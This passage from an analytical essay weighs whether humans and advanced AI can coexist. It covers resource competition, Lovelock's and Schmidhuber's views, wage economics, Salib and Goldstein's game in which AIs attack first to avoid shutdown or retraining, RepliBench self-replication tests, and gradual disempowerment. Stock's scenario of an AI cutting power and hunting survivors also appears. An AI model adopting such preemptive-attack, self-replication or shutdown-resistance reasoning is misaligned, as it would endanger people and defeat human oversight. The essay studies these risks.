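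The growth rates don't appear in the condition. They affect only how long the outcome takes. Suppose that *a* is 0.02, AI is at full capacity, and the human growth rate *r_H* is 2% a year. Once humans are few, their numbers fall by about 2% a year, halving every 35 years. Someone living through this would see falling birth rates or rising food prices, and might not see anything that looked like a conflict.

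The equations also treat populations as continuous quantities, which can shrink towards zero without ever reaching it. In reality, small populations can die out by chance, as Vaesen's simulations of the Neanderthals show, so humans could go extinct even where the equations predict that a few would survive.

The Neanderthals are an example of how small an advantage can drive a competitor to extinction. According to the Russian report on Vidal-Cordasco's study, the same land supported about 35% more modern humans than Neanderthals. If each modern human took as much room from the Neanderthals as another Neanderthal would have, *a* was 1. With that difference in capacity, the Neanderthals could have persisted only if *a* had been below 1/1.35, or about 0.74.

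### Energy, land and water

AI systems don't need food, so they share far fewer needs with people than Neanderthals did with modern humans. But they do need energy, land and water, which people also need.

AI's share of the world's energy use is small so far. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or about 1.5% of the world's total, and AI accounted for only part of that. This is an average of about 0.05 terawatts (TW). Chaisson put humanity's total power use at about 19 TW and the sunlight that the earth absorbs at about 120,000 TW, more than 6,000 times as much, so there seems to be enough energy for both humans and AI.

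Heat limits energy use more tightly than supply does. Nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat. Chaisson calculates that adding about 4,800 TW, or 4% of the sun's contribution, would warm the earth's surface by about 3°C, even with no further greenhouse gas emissions. At the 2% annual growth he assumed, energy use would reach that level in about 280 years. If machines that could build more machines raised growth to 20% a year, it would take about 30 years. Such warming would probably harm crops and people more than computers, which can run in sealed and cooled buildings.

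Chaisson's solution is solar power collected on the ground, because sunlight that reaches the ground warms the earth whether or not a panel catches it first. Sunlight collected in space and beamed down would add heat. Panels on the ground need land, though. By his figures, the earth absorbs about 235 watts per square metre on average, and a 20% efficient panel would turn about 47 of those into electricity. Powering today's data centres this way would take roughly 1,000 square kilometres, less than the area of Greater London. An AI economy that used 1,000 TW, about fifty times what humanity uses now, would need about 21 million square kilometres, or a seventh of all land. Real solar farms need gaps between the panels, so the actual area would be larger.

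Data centres also use water for cooling. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* estimates that American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023, or about half a litre a day for each person in the country. The power stations that supplied them consumed far more. Water is hard to move over long distances, so a data centre can strain a dry town's supply while adding little to the national total.

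AI currently takes up very little of the space that people need. If that changes, it will probably be because landowners choose the most profitable use for their land, as they did in the Amazon. A farmer who could earn more from solar panels than from wheat would grow less wheat, and people could go hungry without anyone intending it.

### Where the model fails

In the equation for AI, AI produces more AI until it runs out of room, but today people decide how many data centres to build. If they held AI at some fixed amount *C*, humans would settle at *K_H* − *a·C*, whatever AI's capacity was. With the overlap of 0.02 that excluded humans before, a ceiling of 250 units would leave humans at 5, and any ceiling below 500 would leave some. This doesn't show that laws could enforce such a ceiling. Ranchers also decide how much forest to clear, and the forest can disappear even if each of them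 decides sensibly.

The positive *b* in the example also means that humans only hinder AI, which is wrong as long as AI needs people to keep it running.

AI could also raise the human capacity, the number of people the environment can support, by helping to breed better crops or build cheaper desalination plants. Suppose that each unit of AI uses up 0.02 units of human capacity but adds 0.025. The net effect, *a*, is then −0.005, so the relationship is cooperative and more AI benefits people. With the other numbers as before, humans settle at about 15, above the 10 they could have reached alone.

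This is the strongest reason to doubt that the model applies, but its force depends on who gets the extra resources. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the total mass of mammals is now about four times what it was before humans spread, while the mass of wild mammals has fallen to about a sixth. The earlier totals are very uncertain, as *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* points out. Records since 1850 are better and show the same pattern. According to the Weizmann Institute of Science, wild mammals have fallen from about 200 million tonnes to 60 million, while humans and their domesticated animals have reached about 1.1 billion. Farmers made the land produce far more food, but they grew it for people and livestock and fenced wild animals out.

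## Would AI have reasons to keep humans around?

AI systems might have reasons to keep people around, whereas farmers had little reason to keep wild animals on their land. AI systems might need living things to cool the planet, need human workers, or gain from trading with people. They might also find people so uninteresting that they leave them alone. Much of the appeal of these arguments is that they don't require AI to be kind, which nobody can yet guarantee.

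### Keeping the planet cool

The British scientist James Lovelock claimed that machines would need living things. He based this on his Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and their surroundings form one system that keeps the earth habitable. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an extract from his book *Novacene* (2019), he predicts the rise of "cyborgs", meaning beings made entirely of engineered materials, not people with implants. They would develop from today's AI, design themselves, and become thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than people. He expects no war between cyborgs and people, because both would need a cool planet.

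Lovelock's reasoning starts with the sun. The London Review of Books' *Our Cyborg Progeny* reports his estimate that the sun's output has risen by 20% over the past 3.5 billion years, which should have heated the earth's surface to 50°C. The average is about 15°C, and he credits life with the difference. In an example reported by the NZ Herald, a conifer stays cooler than a slate roof on a hot day because trees cool themselves by evaporating water. Tiny sea creatures lock carbon into their shells, which pile up as chalk and keep carbon dioxide out of the air.

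In *Gaia's Fever*, another extract from the book, Lovelock puts the limit for any kind of life on an ocean planet at 47°C. A hotter sea releases more water vapour, which traps more heat and warms the sea further. Eventually the oceans would turn into supercritical steam, a dense fluid that dissolves rock. Computers can work at temperatures that would burn human skin, but they couldn't survive supercritical steam. Lovelock thought the whole surface was very unlikely to get anywhere near 47°C in the imaginable future. He worried more that an asteroid or a huge eruption would kill much of the life that removes carbon dioxide, and that an already warm planet would then overheat.

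Many scientists reject the stronger versions of the Gaia hypothesis. Godfrey-Smith, for example, thinks that if living things help keep the planet habitable, they do so as a lucky by-product of their own evolution. The argument about AI requires only that the earth would become dangerously hot without life, so it doesn't depend on this dispute.

But this argument gives AI a reason to protect forests and algae, not people. The London Review of Books makes the same objection, and the figures support it. Humans contain less than a thousandth as much carbon as bacteria. They also burn fossil fuels, which Lovelock himself blames for about half of the rise in carbon dioxide since the last ice age. An AI that wanted a cool planet might well see people as part of the problem.

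In the BBC Science Focus interview *James Lovelock*, Lovelock says people would contribute more through their intelligence than through their metabolism. But he also expects cyborgs to be thousands of times more intelligent than people.

AI might not need the forests forever either. Lovelock writes that cyborgs will need the organic world "initially at least", and The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* adds that they would probably also cool the planet by other kinds of geoengineering. They would have plenty of time to develop these methods, since by Lovelock's figures the sun brightens by only about half a per cent every hundred million years.

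Even if he was right about everything, humans would not control their own affairs. He suggests that cyborgs might exhibit live humans, much as Londoners visit Kew Gardens to look at the plants, and that people would do best to think of themselves as pets. He hopes they will enjoy "a peaceful retirement" during the first stage of the change. Humans would avoid extinction for a while under this arrangement, but they would not be coexisting with the cyborgs.

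### Humans as willing servants

Gregory Stock, a biophysicist, thinks AI has a more immediate reason to keep people, which is that they work for it. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (2026), an extract from his book *Generation AI and the Transformation of Human Being*, he imagines a moderately clever AI deciding how to use humanity. It would have people build power stations, make advanced chips, dig up rare earths and carry phones that record what they say, while believing that the machines served them. He jokes that people already do this, neglecting their families to improve AI while countries spend trillions of dollars competing to improve it faster.

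Stock is right that AI still needs human labour. People run the chip factories and the mines that supply them, build power lines, and replace failed parts and repair cooling systems in data centres. An AI that got rid of these people now would soon stop running. But calling them servants is misleading, because engineers build data centres for wages and for customers, and their employers could stop paying for the data centres.

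This dependence is shrinking at very different speeds across fields, and fastest in research. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work. The exact figure is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to estimate it, but a rise that large in six months is hard to explain by rating errors alone.

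Physical work is changing more slowly. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 industrial robots installed in 2024, more than double the number ten years earlier. Most of them repeat a few movements in a fixed place, so one that welds car doors can't climb a pylon to fix a cable. Better AI could make robots more versatile, but someone would still have to manufacture them.

Copying software is much easier than building hardware. In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests the skills an AI would need to copy itself without help. The AI would have to obtain money and computing power, steal the file that contains its model, install it on another machine and keep it running. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best of the five models tested had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Models could rent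 servers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that none of them posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time. Models are far more capable now and may do better on the tasks they failed. Even a model that passed every test would still be renting machines that people had built and kept supplied with power.

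Oversight is a different kind of dependence. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that as AI agents learn to plan and act for themselves, trust replaces intelligence as the scarce resource. Someone has to check the agents' work, and the amount they can do grows faster than people's capacity to check it. This makes human judgement valuable to anyone who would suffer from a mistake. But supervision, unlike electricity, isn't necessary for an AI to run, and owners can do less checking if it becomes too expensive.

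AI could depend on people for physical work for longer than the average rate of automation suggests. If making a chip takes 1,000 steps and machines can do 990 of them, AI still can't make a chip without people. But it would need only the people who do the other ten steps and those who feed and train them, so this dependence wouldn't protect most of the world's eight billion people.

Stock also describes how the protection could end, though he does not expect it to. A superintelligent AI that had grown tired of people could wait a century while they built robots to run the factories, farms and transport system, then switch itself off. Without power, water or deliveries, 95% of people would die within months, and the rest would have forgotten how to farm. The AI would then restart, with its machines nearly intact, and hunt down the survivors.

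The scenario is extreme, but the plan could work only because people had first made themselves replaceable. Butler's 1863 letter has the same weakness, since its machines also treat people well because they need them. The important question is whether people would still have anything to offer once machines could do every job.

### Trade with a more productive partner

Many economists say AI would have reasons to keep humans around because of comparative advantage, the ability to produce something while giving up less of other output. It can make trade worthwhile even when one party is worse at everything. Suppose that in one day an AI can produce 100 units of research or 50 units of care, while a person can produce 1 unit of research or 5 units of care. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 2 units of research for every unit of care it produces, while the person gives up only 0.2.

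Suppose also that the AI's owner wants 5 units of care and the person wants as much research as possible. They agree to trade one unit of care for one unit of research.

| | The AI's owner ends the day with | The person ends the day with |
|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 90 research and 5 care | 1 research |
| With trade | 95 research and 5 care | 5 research |

An AI and a person can both be better off dividing work between them, even if the person is worse at everything. The economist Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, compares this to an investor who employs a secretary even though he types faster himself, because his time is worth more spent on deals.

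In the same example, the AI could produce the person's daily 5 units of care in a tenth of a day, so nobody will pay the person more per day than a tenth of the cost of an AI-day. If an AI-day costs $1, the person can earn at most $0.10 a day, and if it costs $1,000, at most $100 for the same work.

In general, if a person produces *h* units a day of whatever they are relatively best at, an AI produces *a* units of the same thing, and an AI-day costs *P*, then

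daily wage ≤ (h/a)·P.

The World Bank's line for extreme poverty is $3 a day. At present prices, the person in the example could earn that much only if an AI-day cost at least $30. If the AI became ten times better at care, an AI-day would have to cost at least $300. Comparative advantage guarantees some wage at which hiring the person makes sense, but that wage may be too low to live on.

Smith is hopeful because he thinks *P* could stay high. AI needs computing power, which people don't, and the supply will always be finite. In his example, an AI doctor could produce $1,000 of value in an hour-long appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same computing power could produce $2,000 if used for electrical engineering, so it makes sense to leave the appointment to the human. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* agrees that human time and computing power are different enough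 constraints to keep people in work. Smith also expects the value of AI's time to rise without limit, because a society with more AI is richer and finds more valuable uses for it.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives reason to doubt this last step. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do all economically valuable work with computing power. He assumes that the supply of computing power keeps growing. In his model, its price eventually settles at a constant value instead of rising forever. A worker ends up earning no more than the cost of the computing power that could replace them, which is the same limit as in the example.

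Restrepo also explains why comparative advantage would not reserve essential jobs for people. If AI did all the research and people did all the care, research would keep growing as AI grew while the amount of care stayed the same, and at some point it would be worth using AI for care as well. He calls work "bottleneck" work if growth can't continue without more of it, and gives producing energy, feeding people and advancing science as likely examples. AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it too. He calls other work "supplementary". It may include crafts, hospitality and academic economics, and some of it might be left entirely to people.

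Fortune (2026) reported this as showing that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. In the model, though, people keep such work only where it pays less than it would cost to automate, so the result is less comforting than it sounds.

The model also predicts what happens to workers' share of income. Once AI does all the bottleneck work, total output is at most

Y = A·(Q + C),

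where *Q* is the economy's computing power, *C* is the computing power it would take to reproduce all human work, and *A* is the output from each unit. The share that goes to workers is then at most *C*/(*Q* + *C*). When there is a hundred times as much computing power as it would take to replace everyone, workers get no more than about 1% of all income. As *Q* keeps growing, their share falls towards zero and nearly everything goes to whoever owns the computers.

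Restrepo nevertheless finds that average wages end up higher than before AGI. The care and research example shows how. If AI is plentiful enough to do some of the care as well, competition pushes the person's wage up to the limit of a tenth of an AI-day. That buys 10 units of research, ten times what the person could have produced alone.

But people need food, and Restrepo's basic model has no fixed supply of land. Its output comes only from labour and computing power. If food requires land that solar farms could also use, people might be able to afford less and less food even as they could buy more of what AI makes. If AI made food very cheap, though, a wage of even $0.10 a day could be enough. The dollar amount matters less than whether food prices fall faster than wages.

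Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is more pessimistic. He accepts that two centuries of automation raised wages, but argues that AGI could lower them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that this could happen because each additional worker adds less to output when AI vastly increases the supply of labour. Citing Barnett, it puts the chance that human wages will crash below subsistence at roughly 33% within 20 years and 67% within a century. No economy has ever had AGI, so these numbers are informed guesses at best.

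Horses are the precedent that worries people most. They had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but still lost their jobs when motor vehicles arrived. Smith explains that feed had, if anything, become cheaper, but the city land used for stables and the time people spent caring for horses had become more valuable for other uses. He accepts that the same could happen to people if AI's owners bid up the price of energy. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep some horses for pleasure, but far fewer than before the car, and that no economic law ensures enough jobs for everyone who wants one.

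Smith replies that energy isn't the main obstacle to making more AI. The cost of building a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so much of what limits AI is specific to computing and doesn't deprive people of anything. This is a reasonable description of the present, but it would stop being true if AI found a cheap way to turn energy into chips. Smith now recommends laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy.

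People also differ from horses in that they can own shares in AI companies and vote for governments that tax those companies. A retired person with a pension doesn't starve for lack of a wage, but people supported in this way survive because of their pensions and votes rather than their comparative advantage.

Wages could fall a long way before anyone lost a job. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy of fourteen people who work alone or in firms, then adds AI to the market. In one version, all fourteen keep their jobs, but specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30. As AI becomes more capable, people remain worth hiring only if their pay falls to match their productivity relative to AI, and they take the work only if it pays more than their alternatives. A government that watched only the unemployment rate would therefore miss much of the change.

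All of this assumes that AI would trade with people. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, connect Restrepo's paper to an old comparison in which people are to AGI as ants are to people. Even an AGI would have better things to do than some tasks, so it might pay people to do them. *Comparative Advantage and AI* replies that people don't trade with ants, but take their things or leave them alone. It adds that people and mosquitoes would both gain from a deal in which people supplied stored blood and mosquitoes stopped biting.

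Nobody can make that deal because mosquitoes can't understand an offer. People can, so the comparison exaggerates how hard it would be for AI to trade with them. Its other point, that someone who can take what they want has less reason to trade for it, is harder to dismiss. In the example, the AI's owner gains 5 units of research a day from trading with the person. If the land and energy that support this person could instead run a tenth of an AI, taking them would yield 10 units a day. Comparative advantage shows only that trading is better than not interacting. Whether trading is also better than taking depends on whether people have legal rights that someone will enforce.

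### An AI that ignores people

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, offers a reassurance that doesn't depend on trade or rights. He expects AI to become far more intelligent than people and lose interest in them. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 interview, he argues that most beings are interested mainly in others like themselves, because they share goals and can therefore cooperate or compete. Politicians are interested in other politicians, frogs in other frogs, and superintelligent AIs would be interested in other superintelligent AIs. He says that people are smarter than ants but have not set out to kill them all, and that there are still far more ants than people.

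He also thinks AI would have little reason to stay. In his speech at a United Nations summit on AI, reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he said that most resources lie in space, since the earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light. He predicted that AI would begin to expand this century, and cover the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years. Stock agrees that AI would prefer space, because it works best in a cold vacuum and can't stand water. (He is wrong about the vacuum. A vacuum insulates, as it does in a thermos flask, so a computer in space can lose heat only by radiating it, while data centres on earth can use air and water.)

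The example of ants offers little reassurance, however. Builders who have nothing against ants still pour concrete over their nests, and ants survive because there are so many of them in so many places. The Xerces blue butterfly lived only in San Francisco's dunes, and it died out as the city built over them. An agent that is indifferent to people would have no motive to avoid harming them, even if it had no wish to harm them.

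Schmidhuber's own explanation of interest makes this worse. If beings pay attention to their competitors, AI would have a reason to pay attention to people as long as they controlled land, power stations or launch sites that it wanted. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he expects AIs to have many different goals, often partly in conflict with human ones. Physical resources would then determine which goals helped their AIs to multiply. This is close to the selection for selfish traits that Hendrycks fears. Schmidhuber adds that the survivors will decide afterwards which values were good, which does not seem reassuring for people.

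He has also suggested a reason for AI to like people. According to *Taking the AI's Perspective*, a supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he proposed building AIs whose single goal was to find simple explanations for everything they observed. He expected such an AI to value people because they produce science and art, which are full of patterns with simple explanations.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book, raised an objection with him at a 2009 conference. An AI with this goal could build huge numbers of devices that each generate complicated data from a short starting number and then reveal the number. Each device would give the AI a simple explanation for data that had looked complicated, thousands or millions of times faster than people could. People find this pointless, but an AI that wanted only simple explanations would not. The objection applies to any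 plan to make humans useful for some other goal, because the AI may find a more efficient way to reach that goal without them.

The supplement also cites an experiment from the late 1970s in which the biologist Michael Wade and his colleagues bred beetles in conditions that favoured groups with slower population growth. Some beetles laid fewer eggs, some took longer to grow up, and some ate larvae, but they did not learn to eat less. The experiment shows how a process can reach a target in a way that nobody would have chosen. It is weaker evidence about what goals AI will have, because developers train AI systems on human writing and on human judgements of their answers, which could make their goals less alien than the results of breeding beetles. It is still unknown whether this training makes those goals similar enough to human ones.

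An AI that planned to expand across the galaxy could still use up much of the earth before it left, because it would have to start where the factories, power supply and most accessible ores already are. If many AIs were competing to expand, those that stopped to spare the earth might fall behind early, when a head start mattered most.

Later on, sparing people would take only a tiny share of an AI's resources. An AI that surrounded the sun with solar collectors would darken the earth unless it left a gap for the sunlight that falls on the planet, and that gap would reduce its energy supply by less than a billionth. A completely indifferent AI would have no reason to give up even that much, but one that cared slightly about people might. Schmidhuber's argument would therefore be much stronger if AI were a little less indifferent than he expects.

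## Can law and institutions keep coexistence stable?

People buy bread from bakers they have never met because both sides expect the law to hold them to the deal. Coexistence with AI might also rest on rules, and then it wouldn't matter much whether AI systems cared about people. Goodwill is hard to verify in a system that its makers don't fully understand, and it could vanish when they retrain or replace that system. A law is public and applies to the next system as well as the current one. But someone has to enforce the rules, which becomes harder as AI grows more capable than the enforcers.

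### Why both sides might attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law should let capable AIs make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. Corporations already have these rights. The proposal is meant to protect people, so the argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious.

The argument concerns AIs that have at least partly different goals from people, can anticipate what people will do, and are roughly as powerful as people, within a wide margin. Under present law, such an AI would be its owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather have one that shares 80%, so it would have a reason to shut the AI down or retrain it. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to attack first, and not to limit the attack to its owner, because police and governments would side with the owner. The company would benefit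 from shutting down or retraining its AI, but everyone would share the risk of an attack.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a game. Each side either attacks, trying to disable the other for good, or leaves it alone. The payoffs are invented numbers that represent how much each side gets of what it wants.

| | AIs attack | AIs keep the peace |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
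| **Humans keep the peace** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by keeping the peace. If AIs keep the peace, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by keeping the peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

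Threatening AIs with punishment wouldn't help, because an AI that expects people to delete it has nothing more to lose. A ban on deleting AIs might help, but only if the two sides have a total payoff of more than 4,000 to share. People would still make AIs work for them. AIs would put up with this only if they got more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting, and people would prefer it to leaving AIs alone only if they got more than 3,000. With a total of 5,000, for example, people could take 3,500 and leave 1,500. AIs might also doubt that people would keep the ban, because people give something up by keeping it and may want to strike before AIs grow stronger.

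### How trade changes the numbers

In the table, the payoff against a peaceful opponent is 3,000 for peace and 5,000 for attacking. To make peace the better choice, its payoff must rise above that of attacking, or the payoff of attacking must fall below that of peace. People could lower the attacker's payoff by arranging to destroy computers and power stations if AIs took over, though such a system could also go off by mistake. Salib and Goldstein mention this idea in passing, but their main proposal is to raise the payoff of peace through trade.

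A treaty not to attack wouldn't be enough, because an attack might leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts. For example, an AI could design a vaccine in return for computing time, and sue if the buyer didn't provide the time. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. A successful attack brings 5,000 but ends all trade. If the two sides stay at peace, each will have gained 5,001 after 1,667 trades, which is more than an attack would have brought, and they can keep trading.

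This makes peace the better reply to peace, but it leaves one number in the table unchanged. A side that keeps the peace while the other attacks still gets nothing, so a side that expects an attack should attack too. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains a possible outcome. How much trust peace requires depends on how much trade is worth. If *V* is the total value of trade to each side and *p* is the probability that the other side keeps the peace, then keeping the peace yields *p·V* on average and attacking yields 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*). Peace is better only if

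p > 1,000/(V − 4,000).

| Trades each side expects | Value of peace | How sure each must be that the other won't attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | About 4% |

The 1,667 trades are therefore barely enough, but if both sides expect to keep trading for long enough, peace makes sense even when they hardly trust each other. Salib and Goldstein think the law could also create some of that trust, because a legislature that gave AIs these rights would show that people understood the gains from trade and meant to keep them.

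The model leaves out the possibility that trade will end. If that risk is high enough, no number of future trades can make peace worth more than attacking, so Salib and Goldstein are too optimistic when they write that discounting future gains would, in general, only raise the number of trades needed. Suppose that after each trade there is a probability *q* that no more will follow, perhaps because AIs no longer want anything people sell. The expected value of trade is then 3/*q*, which exceeds the attacker's 5,000 only if *q* is below 0.06%. The chance that trade will end must therefore stay below about 20% a year for partners who trade every day, and about 3% a year for those who trade once a week. The model also keeps the attacker's total at 5,000 however late the attack comes, although years of trade would leave more to seize.

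There is some evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But this evidence may not apply to trade between humans and AIs, because Hindus and Muslims can't copy themselves and neither group could easily do without the other's work.

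The same article includes a historical counterexample. Portuguese inquisitors went after rich merchants of Jewish descent and took everything their victims owned. This damaged Portugal's trade, but the king and nobles could do little to stop the inquisitors. Salib and Goldstein use the case to explain why AIs would need legal protection from people. It is also a warning for people, because the merchants' usefulness to the country did not protect them from those who could profit by robbing them.

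### When one side is much stronger

Salib and Goldstein accept that an all-powerful AI would have no reason to trade, but they argue that an AI would have to be extremely powerful before attack became the better choice. It would need to win while losing almost nothing, and before people could destroy the things it wanted. They also rely on comparative advantage, which may keep people employable but doesn't guarantee a wage they can live on. They concede that an AI short of energy might prefer to take the world's power supply and let people starve.

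Even where peace remains the better choice, the terms get worse for the weaker side. In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side can therefore expect 40% from a war and should accept any deal that offers more. If an AI instead had a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 2%, it could expect about 97% from fighting, so it would leave humans at most about 3% in a deal.

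Such an AI would also have little need for courts, because it could collect its debts without suing anyone. But a person who won a case against it would need someone strong enough to make it pay. If the police were AIs too, that person would depend on their willingness to enforce the judgment.

AIs could also come to own most wealth without breaking any contracts. Suppose they start with 1% of all wealth and reinvest nearly everything they earn, so their wealth grows by 15% a year while human wealth grows by 3%. They would own more than half after 42 years and 90% after 62. By then people would be about six times as rich as at the start, so many might see nothing wrong.

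Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. For example, courts might recognise an AI's property only as long as it didn't use its wealth to become more able to harm people. They also think that giving AIs a right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their affairs private would make people less safe. These limits would help against an AI that was preparing an attack, but less against one that bought farmland and covered it with solar panels, since a judge might not see an ordinary land purchase as preparation for harm.

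### How people could lose influence without an attack

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI attacked or sought power. Economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well, partly because they needed people to function. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting or going on strike, and also without trying, because firms need workers and governments need taxpayers. AI that replaced people in these roles would remove this unintended influence and weaken the deliberate kind.

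In the economy, firms make what people want because most people earn wages to spend. Workers' pay has made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. If AI does the work, the money goes to the owners of AI, or to the AIs themselves, and firms will produce for them. Competition also pushes firms to drop human oversight, as Hendrycks argues. Employers must pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers but have few such obligations for AI. Students may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would leave employers with fewer qualified people and more reason to automate.

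Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the first, people stay rich but have less and less influence on economic decisions. In the second, AIs outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs. A flowchart in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) shows only the absolute kind, with people losing their jobs and then being unable to afford necessities. The remedies it suggests include making sure that people's needs are met, which would keep them alive but wouldn't restore their say in what the economy produces.

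Ideas have depended on people to survive and spread, which has limited how harmful they can become. A belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. If AIs also write, recommend and pass on ideas, a belief could spread even while it ruined the people who held it. An early and fairly harmless example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted its outbursts, journalists wrote about them, and the texts entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies will now behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. A pattern can therefore pass from one AI to another through public texts, though in this case people did most of the spreading.

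Human culture could flourish and still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America. Many Indigenous artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them.

States have depended on people for taxes, administration and defence. Governments that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend the vote. Governments funded by oil revenue need their taxpayers less and tend to listen to them less. Taxes on AI companies could have the same effect in many more countries. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, which limits what a ruler can order, but a ruler with obedient autonomous weapons would not face that limit. AI surveillance could also help governments stop protests before they begin, and AI-drafted laws might become too complex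 for citizens to follow.

Oil states are the best evidence for this part of the argument, but Norway is an exception. It was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so institutions that are already strong may survive a new source of revenue. Norway still needs its citizens' work, though, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state can do without that work.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state can influence each other for harm as easily as for good, so we can't count on a healthy state to correct a failing economy, or a healthy culture to correct a failing state. The tobacco industry, for instance, used its profits for decades to shape both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Easing a problem in one system can also make problems in another worse. If the state taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who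 have lost their jobs, it protects their income but leaves them dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. Owning shares may not be enough to keep people's power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocrats, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

### Whether AIs should own property

To slow this process, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring it, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue to support human participation, and building AI delegates that represent people faithfully. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that gives up the gains from AI may fall behind one that doesn't.

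One of their suggestions is to restrict AI ownership of assets, which conflicts directly with Salib and Goldstein's proposal. Owning property gives AIs a reason not to attack, but it would also speed up any gradual loss of human influence, so the better policy depends on which danger is greater.

A tax could reduce the conflict. In the earlier example, an annual tax of about 10.4% on AI wealth would bring its growth down to 3% and hold the AIs' share at 1%. But the higher the tax, the less AIs gain from peace, and Salib and Goldstein warn that extreme taxation would make AIs' rights nearly worthless. The tax would be easiest to introduce while AIs own little, since they would have less to lose and less money to spend opposing it.

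### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in Kulveit and colleagues' account hardly react to what is happening to them. The account describes feedback that makes the problem worse, and he thinks it neglects feedback that would slow it. He expects people to notice, organise and fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America went on strike partly over AI and demanded rules to protect its members. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

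Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would spread evenly. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies, so AI could affect people there differently than in the United States. He expects conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost theirs to it.

Jedlička is right that resistance is likely, but his examples don't show that it would succeed. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The striking writers had leverage because the studios needed scripts, and a strike has much less force when AI can write them. Kulveit and colleagues think AI-equipped security forces could put down a revolt. Jedlička finds their treatment of revolt too brief, but he doesn't explain how protesters would overcome such forces.

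His argument is more convincing about the near future, when employers and governments still need people. He stresses that early decisions can be hard to reverse, as when Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between railway companies over the width of their tracks. Differences between countries could also help, because if one country found a good way to keep people in charge, others could copy it. But that country would have to avoid falling too far behind its rivals in the meantime.

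### Who sets the goals

To tell whether people had lost control, one would need to know what control is. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can be in control without commanding every AI system. They can also lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI merely disrupts what they are trying to do. Control requires four things:

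- **Goal-setting.** People can choose goals and change them later.
- **A control loop.** They can observe what is happening, decide what to do and act.
- **Requisite variety.** They have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- **Goal alignment.** Those who carry out different parts of the work aren't pulling in different directions.

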